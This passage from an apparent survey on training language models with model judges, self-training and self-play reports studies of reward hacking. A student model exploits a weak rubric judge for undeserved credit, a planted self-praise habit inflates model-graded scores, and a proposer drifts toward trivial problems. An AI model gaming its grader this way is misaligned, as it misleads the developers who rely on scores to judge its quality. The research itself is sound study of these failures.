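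Grading by a second model may not reveal the damage. In these experiments, the student that learned self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while the student trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, which a model grades, the self-praising student scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that its new habits matched the judge model's preferences.

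Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied biases that nobody had planted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of these criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

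Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Even with the stronger judge, a student model that learns to write something close to the required point can earn undeserved credit.

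Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the student write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were under the student model with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the student improved, and stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the student stopped improving according to the three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end, so they didn't provide this warning.

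A developer can also make the rubric harder to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the student was never graded on a fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. This reduces the reward for exploiting any one criterion, but it can't make up for criteria that the rubric never included.

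### A joke, a proof and medical advice

A joke succeeds if its audience finds it funny, so a model's score is a prediction of whether people will laugh. That prediction could be good enough to discard hopeless jokes with little effort. But a student trained on it would learn what the judge predicts people will laugh at, including jokes that have gone stale through repetition. J-Zero's way of training the judge is unlikely to help, because a joke assembled from separately written parts isn't reliably funnier than one written in a single attempt. The developer needs new reactions from people who share the intended audience's tastes, because a rater who dislikes puns is a poor guide to an audience that loves them.

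Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how many readers it convinces, since many may accept an argument that contains a false step. If the proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker can determine whether it is valid. Otherwise, mathematicians and models can both make mistakes, so the developer should compare how often each finds errors in proofs already known to be valid or invalid.

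A model that is generally a good judge may still miss a false step in a solution. Yuan and colleagues found that their self-rewarding model improved on most kinds of request but not on mathematics or logical reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes judging each step separately. This might expose a false step, but only if the model recognises it as false.

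Evaluating medical advice requires both kinds of judgement. The safety of a dose is a matter of fact, but whether the patient can understand the advice and whether it respects what he wants from treatment depend partly on him. His satisfaction is poor evidence that the dose is right, and a pharmacist checking the dose may not notice that the explanation is frightening.

A rubric can include both, but Mahmoud and colleagues show that it can easily miss what matters most. Even after training with the stronger judge, their student had improved more at meeting the rubric's criteria than at giving advice. When the three top models used the rubric, they preferred the student's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained student gained 1.07 points for completeness but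 lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. The student wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. No doctors took part in this comparison, so it doesn't measure medical quality directly. But model judges tend to favour long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter originals more convincing. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing such gaps before training starts. For medicine, that means asking clinicians which errors would be dangerous as well as which facts an answer should mention. Despite their results, Lee and colleagues recommended that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine and law.

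### Are model judges better than typical raters?

There is a good case that strong model judges already do better than the average paid rater. On summaries, PaLM 2 agreed with human choices 78% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time. A model can predict people's choices better than other people do if individual raters are noisy. Suppose each rater independently sides with the majority 85% of the time. Two raters would then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of comparisons. A model that agrees with individual raters 78% of the time would have to side with the majority on 90% of comparisons, so it would predict majority opinion better than a typical rater does.

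Model judges have also improved greatly since PaLM 2. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used for checking agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. Most crowdworkers couldn't judge medical or scientific answers, and those who could would cost far more than a model.

The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Lee and colleagues measured it only on comparisons where the human raters had been confident. More importantly, agreement on ordinary answers doesn't show how a judge will perform once a student is training against it. Before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the majority of the three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, but by the end of training most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. Some of this would happen with any imperfect judge, because borderline criteria are the most likely to change, but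 the undeserved share rose from 39% to 65% during training.

A typical human rater would make more random mistakes than a strong model, but a group of raters is harder to exploit with a single trick than one model that makes every decision. Raters can also change their minds when a phrase they once liked starts to appear in every answer, which a fixed judge model or a reward model trained on old human choices can't do. For routine comparisons, a strong model is often a better judge than one hurried person, and paying for thousands of ordinary ratings is hard to justify. Human judgement is worth more when it comes from experts or the intended audience, and when they review the student model's output late in training, after it has had time to learn its judge's weaknesses.

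## Learning from one's own checked attempts

When a program can check whether an answer is right, a developer needs neither human raters nor a judge model. In self-training, a model writes many attempts at each problem, a verifier discards those that fail, and the developer trains the model on the rest. Because the model is its own teacher, the developer doesn't need a stronger model or thousands of worked solutions written by people. Almost all the outside information comes from the problems and the verifier's pass-or-fail results.

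Researchers disagree about how much a model can gain this way. It could already write every answer it learns from, so the training may only make it write the good ones more often.

### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and collections of questions that had correct answers but no reasoning. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a supermarket, a fruit basket and a fruit market.

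The researchers first show the model roughly ten questions with the reasoning written out, followed by a new question, and the model writes its own reasoning and answer in the same style. If the answer is correct, the researchers keep the reasoning. If not, they give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the answer is the grocery cart, for example, the model might write that shoppers hold their groceries in a cart until they pay. The researchers save this reasoning without the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-J on everything they have kept, have the new model attempt the questions again, and repeat until accuracy stops rising.

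These are the scores, in per cent, on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and school word problems (GSM8K):

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Correct answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone. The hints helped little on GSM8K, where they added only 0.5% of the training problems to the set the model learned from.

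STaR checks only the final answer. On a question with five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning passes. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the examples it kept only restated the question as a reason for the answer. Making the sampled attempts more varied worsened the problem, because more of them reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't start learning this way even on addition.

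*EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as a baseline, describes another drawback. The training often raises accuracy but worsens calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. This is plausible because every example the model learns from ends in a correct answer, and none shows it when to be uncertain.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a simpler version, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They left out STaR's hints, which in early trials had produced many solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. They sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. On competition mathematics and programming, this improved the models more than training on human-written solutions did. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were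 overfitting to a few thousand training problems.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

STaR alternates between attempting a whole set of questions and training on the results. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) updates the model after each small batch, so the next attempts come from a slightly different model. RLVR also uses the wrong attempts, which STaR throws away.

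According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of reasoning, only instructions in the prompt to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, reaching hundreds or thousands of tokens. The model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering a step. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so these habits must have spread because they led to more correct answers. The reward didn't encourage readable reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution.

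R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose further, from 77.9% to 86.7%, when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem. Even after millions of attempts in training, the model sometimes failed on problems it could solve.

### The gap between writing and checking

STaR and R1-Zero both checked attempts against outside answers. Without such answers, a model has to check its own work, which helps only if it is better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Recognising a good answer is often easier. For example, checking a finished sudoku only takes a look at each row, column and box, while solving one takes search.

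In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this difference by having a base model write 128 answers to each question and judge each one. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers the model keeps after judging them minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose 40% of the answers are correct, and the model keeps 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then keeps half of all its answers, and 64% of those are correct, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it kept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, and training on the kept answers would teach it nothing about which answers are right.

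The gap varied a lot by task. On factual questions, Alibaba's Qwen2 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 29% and 41% correctly, but their gaps were below 1 point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that lacks a fact has little to check an answer against. On four-by-four sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8%, but its gap was 17 points. The three smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap because they judged solutions too poorly to benefit, even though checking a sudoku is in principle much easier than solving one.

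On school mathematics, the smallest models also failed to improve themselves. For larger models, the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute when Song and colleagues measured it relative to the room left for improvement. They also had one model check another's answers. The gap grew when the model checking the answers was stronger, but shrank when the model writing them was stronger, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

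Over repeated cycles of writing, checking and training, the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format, so a rise in the test score after self-training can be larger than the gain in problem solving.

### How many attempts it takes

An outside verifier removes the need for the model to judge well, but the model still has to produce something worth keeping. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

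$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 56% with 16 attempts and 81% with 32. If its success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. For a whole test, pass@k is the average of these chances across all the problems, or the share of problems the model is expected to solve at least once in k attempts.

Training can raise a model's pass@k at small k and lower it at large k. Suppose a test has ten problems and a base model solves each of them in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 54%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 60%.

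### Yue's curves

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other developers had trained by RLVR. The trained models were better at k = 1, in one case by nearly 30%. As k grew, the base models caught up with them and overtook them on every mathematics test. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics with pictures, though some of the starting models in those tests had already been trained to follow instructions.

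When Yue and colleagues trained a model with RLVR, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones. By contrast, a distilled R1 model scored higher than its base model at every k they tested, which they took as a sign that a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning.

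Lucky guesses can inflate scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would get 64% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore can't be the whole explanation, but with so few problems, we can't tell how much it contributed to the curves. The programming results are stronger evidence because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

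Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring the probability that the base model assigned to them. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones. This is direct evidence that training had not produced new kinds of solutions, but it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems.

The fall in pass@k shows that the trained models' attempts had become less varied, so when one attempt failed, many others usually failed in similar ways. Making the output more random recovered only part of the loss. RLVR may not always cause this fall. Singh and colleagues reported that ReST-EM improved pass@k, but the two results conflict only if they hold at equally large values of k. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would let a model overtake its base model.

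### Longer training and easier problems first

In ProRL (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia tested longer training by giving a small distilled R1 model more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The KL penalty kept the model close to an older copy of itself, so they regularly replaced that copy with a newer one to let the model keep changing. On many tasks, the trained model had a higher pass@k than the starting model even at large k, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The biggest gains came where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, pass@k at large k stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

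ProRL is good evidence that the narrowing isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that the new solutions were impossible before training. If a model fails all 256 attempts at a puzzle, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If it also failed 256 times on each of 100 similar puzzles, the upper limit on its average success rate would fall to about 0.012%, but no finite number of failures can lower that limit to zero.

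*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues. A curriculum orders problems by difficulty, so that a model practises on those it can sometimes solve before harder ones. STaR's addition experiment had already shown why the order might matter. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and longer ones almost never. Without hints, it learned in stages, and usually did poorly on sums of one length until it did well on those one digit shorter. In a later run with hints, it also solved many sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any it had trained on.

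Training changes parameters that the model uses for every problem, so a success on one sum can raise the success rate on another that the model has never solved. A filter that only chose among finished answers could not do this.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why a model might improve with no outside information. In this theory, self-training can help even if it can't create information that isn't already in the model, because the model may contain good answers that are hard to get out of it. Sharpening is training that moves probability towards the answers the model itself rates most highly.

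In the simplest version, the model's rating of an answer is the probability it gives to the whole text. Suppose a solution begins with "Let x" 60% of the time and "By symmetry" 40% of the time. "Let x" has ten possible continuations with a 10% chance each, so every complete solution that begins this way has a probability of 6%. "By symmetry" has one continuation with a 90% chance, which gives a complete solution with a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next piece of text begins with "Let x", so it does not produce the solution with the highest probability.

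Huang and colleagues tested whether the answers a model assigns high probability tend to be right. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from the model and chose the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than taking the most likely token at every step. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers kept much of the improvement in the cases they tried.

They also proved that, for methods that only draw answers and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the base model gives its most likely answer. That average is 20 if p is always 5%, and a million if p is always one in a million. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers can need far fewer samples, but only if the problem has enough structure that one answer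 provides information about others.

This theory concerns the answers a model prefers. If a model prefers a wrong answer, sharpening would make it more reliably wrong. A verifier with outside information prevents this, and the main obstacle is then the probability of a correct answer rather than p. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), still lists the limits of self-improvement from synthetic data among the field's open problems.

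### Text that nobody checked

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, a weaker signal than a verifier's might be enough. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried almost the weakest signal possible. They had base models generate text from only a start-of-text marker, with no question or instruction. They then fine-tuned the models on about 5 million tokens of this text, without checking whether any of it was true or useful.

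Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection didn't have this effect. The gain in mathematics was fragile. When the model trained on the most varied text, its GSM8K score jumped early and then fell back towards its starting level. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, improved only on multiple-choice comprehension tests. It made no progress in mathematics and got worse at programming.

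The small Qwen model learned most from its own text, less from that of a larger model in the same series, and less still from that of Qwen3-8B, even though that model is newer and stronger. Llama's text was the least useful and often made the model worse. Alemohammad and colleagues infer that the training recovers latent abilities, and that it works only when the text suits the model being trained.

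The researchers found evidence against some simpler explanations for the gain. They removed any text that shared an eight-word sequence with the test questions, and the passages least similar to GSM8K's problems helped as much as the others. Two Pythia models also became much less likely to recite their original training data, even in runs where their test scores rose, so the gain probably didn't come from memorised passages.

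The experiment can show that a small model's scores can rise when no information about right answers enters the training, but not that a latent skill is responsible. The model may have learned to finish its answers properly or keep to a format, as some of Song and colleagues' models did. The idea that some text suits a student better also still mostly describes the results without explaining them, since Alemohammad and colleagues didn't measure how each text changed the model.

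In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that random or even incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math, but not Llama or OLMo models. Karan and Du (2026) nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning by sampling more cleverly from the base model, without further training. Both results support the view that RLVR often brings out existing ability. They are also a reason for caution about Yue and colleagues' conclusions, which rest largely on Qwen models. If Qwen's pretraining left it with an unusual amount of untapped ability, other models may have more to learn from a verifier.

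### One success in a million attempts

Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in a million attempts. With 16 attempts at each question, as in R1-Zero's training, only about one question in 62,500 would produce a success to learn from. If all 5.3 million of R1-Zero's attempts had gone to such problems, about five would have succeeded. At k = 1,024, pass@k would be 0.1%, so almost any test would show that the model couldn't do the task. But someone who ran ten million attempts would find about ten correct solutions and could call the ability latent.

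By that standard, a program that prints random six-digit numbers has a latent ability to solve any problem with a six-digit answer. Yue and colleagues accept this objection, noting that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. Their argument relies on the base models having succeeded within a practical number. Whether an ability counts as latent or new therefore depends partly on how many attempts are allowed.

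The effect of rewarding a rare success depends on how the model reached it. If the model guessed the right number, the reward teaches it only the answer to that problem. If it used a method that it almost never tries but that works whenever it does, a few rewarded attempts might be enough to spread the method to other problems. Measuring pass@k before training would not distinguish these cases, but testing the model on new problems after training would.

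Success may also depend on several steps. Suppose a problem takes six, the model gets each one right 10% of the time, and any mistake makes the solution fail. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But on problems that need only one of these steps, 16 attempts give it an 81% chance of at least one success. If training on these easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, its chance of solving the full problem becomes 0.9⁶, or 53%, even though it may never have been trained on a correct solution to a six-step problem.

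Each side of the dispute is partly right about this case. As Yue and colleagues would say, the training only made existing steps more reliable. But a capability is a measurable success rate on new cases, and in practice the model could not solve the full problem until it had this training. Easier problems made this possible, and people have to provide them unless the model can create its own.

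## Self-play: learning from copies of oneself

In self-play, a model's opponents, partners or problem-setters are copies or earlier versions of itself. The method comes from games, where a copy is a useful opponent because it is about as strong as the model being trained. A beginner that only plays a champion loses every game and learns little from the results, just as R1-Zero learned little from a question it got wrong in all 16 attempts. Against a copy, the model wins about half the time, and the copy improves as the model does. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the moves or demonstrate better ones.

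### From backgammon to Go

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It used a small neural network to estimate each side's chances in a position, and it chose the moves with the best estimates for both sides. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After more than a million games, it played nearly as well as the best human players. The dice helped it learn by leading it into positions it would not have chosen. The strongest versions also used features of the board that people had designed.

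Go has no dice and far more possible positions than backgammon. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position as input and returns a probability p for every legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

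Before each move, the program explored 1,600 continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, the search picks the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result the move has led to so far and a bonus for exploration. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the formula for programs of this kind. Leaving out a slowly changing factor, the bonus is

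$$U=P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. Suppose N is 100 and the network gives two moves a probability of 20% each. A move the search has never tried gets a bonus of 2, and one it has tried 19 times gets 0.1. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates as probable, but shifts away from those that turn out badly. The final share of tries for each move, π, is usually a better guide to good play than the network's probabilities, p, because the search also evaluates positions that could follow.

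When the game ends, every position gets the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then minimises

$$L=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term trains the estimate of the result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's move probabilities and the network's. If the network gave three moves 30%, 50% and 20%, and the search spent 75%, 19% and 6% of its tries on them, the term is 1.13. It would fall to 0.70 if the network matched the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, discourages large parameters θ, which helps prevent overfitting.

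This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the student network itself, using search to look ahead. Once the network has learned to imitate the search results, it guides the next search better, and that search produces better results to imitate.

DeepMind reported the results in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat a stronger predecessor, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. The larger network's rating was 5,185 with search and only 3,055 without, so it had not learned everything the search could find. AlphaZero, trained by nearly the same method, then beat the leading programs in chess and shogi.

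Such programs can also teach language models. Molfetta and colleagues trained search programs on board games through self-play, then turned the programs' records into written comparisons of possible moves. Software checked these comparisons by replaying the moves. Training on them raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%, although the records contained no mathematics problems. The size of the gain varied between models.

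### Zero-sum games and cycles

Self-play works best in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so a program that finds this strategy needs no information about its opponent. In cooperative games, however, two copies can settle on conventions that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand. The next section discusses this problem.

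However, the score in self-play doesn't show progress, because two equal copies average zero whether they are weak or strong. A developer has to test the program against older versions or outside opponents, and even a win over the previous version can be misleading.

Suppose a developer trains each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program only to beat the last. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every game against its predecessor, but after three rounds of training the program is back where it started. The safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Someone who instead plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 points a game to an opponent who always plays paper.

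Training against a mixture of all earlier versions avoids the simple cycle, because the program's average play over time then moves towards choosing each move a third of the time. Some developers go further and maintain a league of varied opponents.

Cycles matter less in Go, where a stronger player usually beats a weaker one whatever their styles. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that they still occur. The researchers trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo, a very strong open-source program that had learned through self-play. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. In the best-known attack, the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and gradually surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late. Amateurs could beat the attackers but lose easily to KataGo, so the three form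 a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, used this attack himself to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo.

KataGo trained against copies of itself that didn't use the attack either, so it had little chance to learn a defence. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three remedies: adding positions from the attack to the training games, alternating between training new attackers and retraining the program against them, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Self-play can therefore make a program far stronger than any person while leaving it vulnerable to an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

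### Models that set their own problems

Most tasks people give language models have no opponent or winner, so developers have used a different form of self-play. One copy of the model, the proposer, sets problems, and another, the solver, answers them. This could supply the easier practice problems that a model needs before it can solve hard ones.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model acts as both proposer and solver of problems about short Python programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, with the input [4, 9, 7]. Python runs it and gets 7. In the first kind of problem, the solver sees the program and the input and has to give the output. In the second, it sees the program and the output and has to give an input that produces that output, so [7, 8] would also be correct. In the third, it sees several inputs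 and outputs with a short description and has to write the program, which Python then tests on examples the solver hasn't seen. Software rejects proposed programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

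If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. It earns 0.125 for a problem solved in 7 of 8 attempts, and nothing for one that the solver always or never solves. This favours problems that are barely possible, but a few attempts aren't enough to reliably distinguish them from impossible ones. If the solver's true success rate on a problem is 10%, it would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and the proposer would then earn nothing for a good problem.

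Python can't check every kind of problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the solver vote on the answers to mathematics problems. They started with two copies of a base model and trained them separately. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the proposer earns

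$$r=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five answers agree and 0.4 when only two do. The researchers keep problems on which between three and seven answers agree, and train the solver to give the majority's answer.

If six of the ten answers contain the same mistake, R-Zero rewards the solver for repeating it. The proposer's reward makes this more likely because it favours problems on which the solver's answers differ, where a vote is least reliable. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a strong model such as GPT-4.

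Both methods still improved their models. The two sets of scores below come from different tests, so only the gains within each method are comparable:

| Method and tests | Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, coding and mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
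| | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| R-Zero, mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 | 7.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.7 | 5.1 |
| | OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| | OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 38.5 | 2.1 |

Huang and colleagues also give slightly different gains for the two Qwen models, of 6.5 and 5.5 points. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. Larger Qwen models gained more from Absolute Zero, but R-Zero shows no such pattern. The gains were smaller for Llama and for OctoThinker, which was built from Llama. Qwen models also improved greatly in earlier experiments when trained with random rewards, so some of their gain here may have little to do with the quality of the problems.

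It is also unclear how much the proposer's training contributes. In R-Zero, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen solver achieved about two-thirds of the full gain, reaching 52.1%, when it trained on problems from an untrained proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a similar test of Absolute Zero's reward. Rewarding the proposer raised the average on coding tests from 55.0% to 56.9% but did not improve the mathematics score, which was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The version without the reward was run only once, and its proposer still changed during training because it shared the solver's parameters. Even so, much of the improvement seems to come from practice on checked problems, however the model chooses them.

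### Why the loops stall

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for 40 days, while R-Zero's models soon got worse. The smallest (0.6 billion parameters) peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after the third. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero to compare it with their own method, its performance declined after two rounds.

Loops with a reliable checker stall too, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models with Absolute Zero's setup, where Python provides the answers. The solver eventually got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. They also cite Zhao and colleagues' observation that the proposer tended to drift towards trivial programs that return their input.

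Liu and colleagues argue that such loops produce more data without giving the model more to learn. How much it learns depends on how much reusable structure it can find in the new problems with its available parameters and compute. It finds no new structure in problems it has mastered, or in problems so hard that they look like noise to it. A reward based on the success rate avoids both extremes, but it doesn't distinguish a new kind of problem from the hundredth variation on an old one, because the solver might get either right half the time.

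They estimated this quantity with a measure called epiplexity, which fluctuated during self-play instead of rising steadily. Problems in which the solver had to write the program contained much more to learn than the other two kinds. Stronger proposers also wrote problems with more to learn, but past a certain size, larger solvers found less structure, which the researchers attribute to memorising the problems.

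They propose three remedies:

- The solver's progress should feed back into the proposer and the verifier. For example, a model can write new problems by working backwards from its improved solutions.
- The model's capacity should grow as the problems get richer, through more parameters or longer reasoning.
- The system should look for outside information that suits its current weaknesses, and vary how it turns that information into problems.

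Liu and colleagues did not build a system with all three remedies, so their experiments support their explanation of the problem better than their proposed solution. They also acknowledge that few researchers have tested the measure and that a model can learn structure that doesn't help with any task. Chu and colleagues' J-Zero trains the judge alongside the solver and avoided R-Zero's early decline, which is some evidence for the first remedy.

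### Documents, environments and new games

If a loop runs out of things to learn, a developer can add outside material. SPICE (2025) gives the proposer documents from a large collection and has it write questions from them. Because only the proposer sees the document, the model can set itself questions whose answers it couldn't have produced from memory, and the answers no longer depend on a vote. They are only as good as the document and the proposer's reading of it, and the shop page about the intercooler showed how easily a model misreads a source. Liu and colleagues also object that questions from a fixed collection don't keep up with an improving solver, so the method comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on that collection.

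*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds whole environments from documents. Each environment is a program that a model acts in over several steps. In a simple example, the program picks a secret five-letter word and the model has six guesses, with feedback on the letters after each. The same model is both the proposer, which writes the environments, and the solver, which learns to act in them. The proposer draws on the documents and a memory of its earlier environments, and writes a hint for each new one. Its reward is the solver's score with the hint minus the solver's score without it. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without, the proposer earns 0.5. It earns nothing if the environment is impossible or so easy that the hint makes no difference.

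An environment where the task is to guess a random number, and the hint is the number itself, would earn this reward in full but teach the solver nothing. SPADE's training procedure includes checks on the environments and measures against reward hacking. Another risk is that the same model writes both the problem and the code that scores it.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method with fixed environments on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also raised the model's scores on two tests of tool use, by 5.7 and 13.9 points. The researchers found that both the documents and the memory were important to these results. The gains are good evidence for adapting the environments to the solver, though they don't show that the improvement would continue indefinitely.

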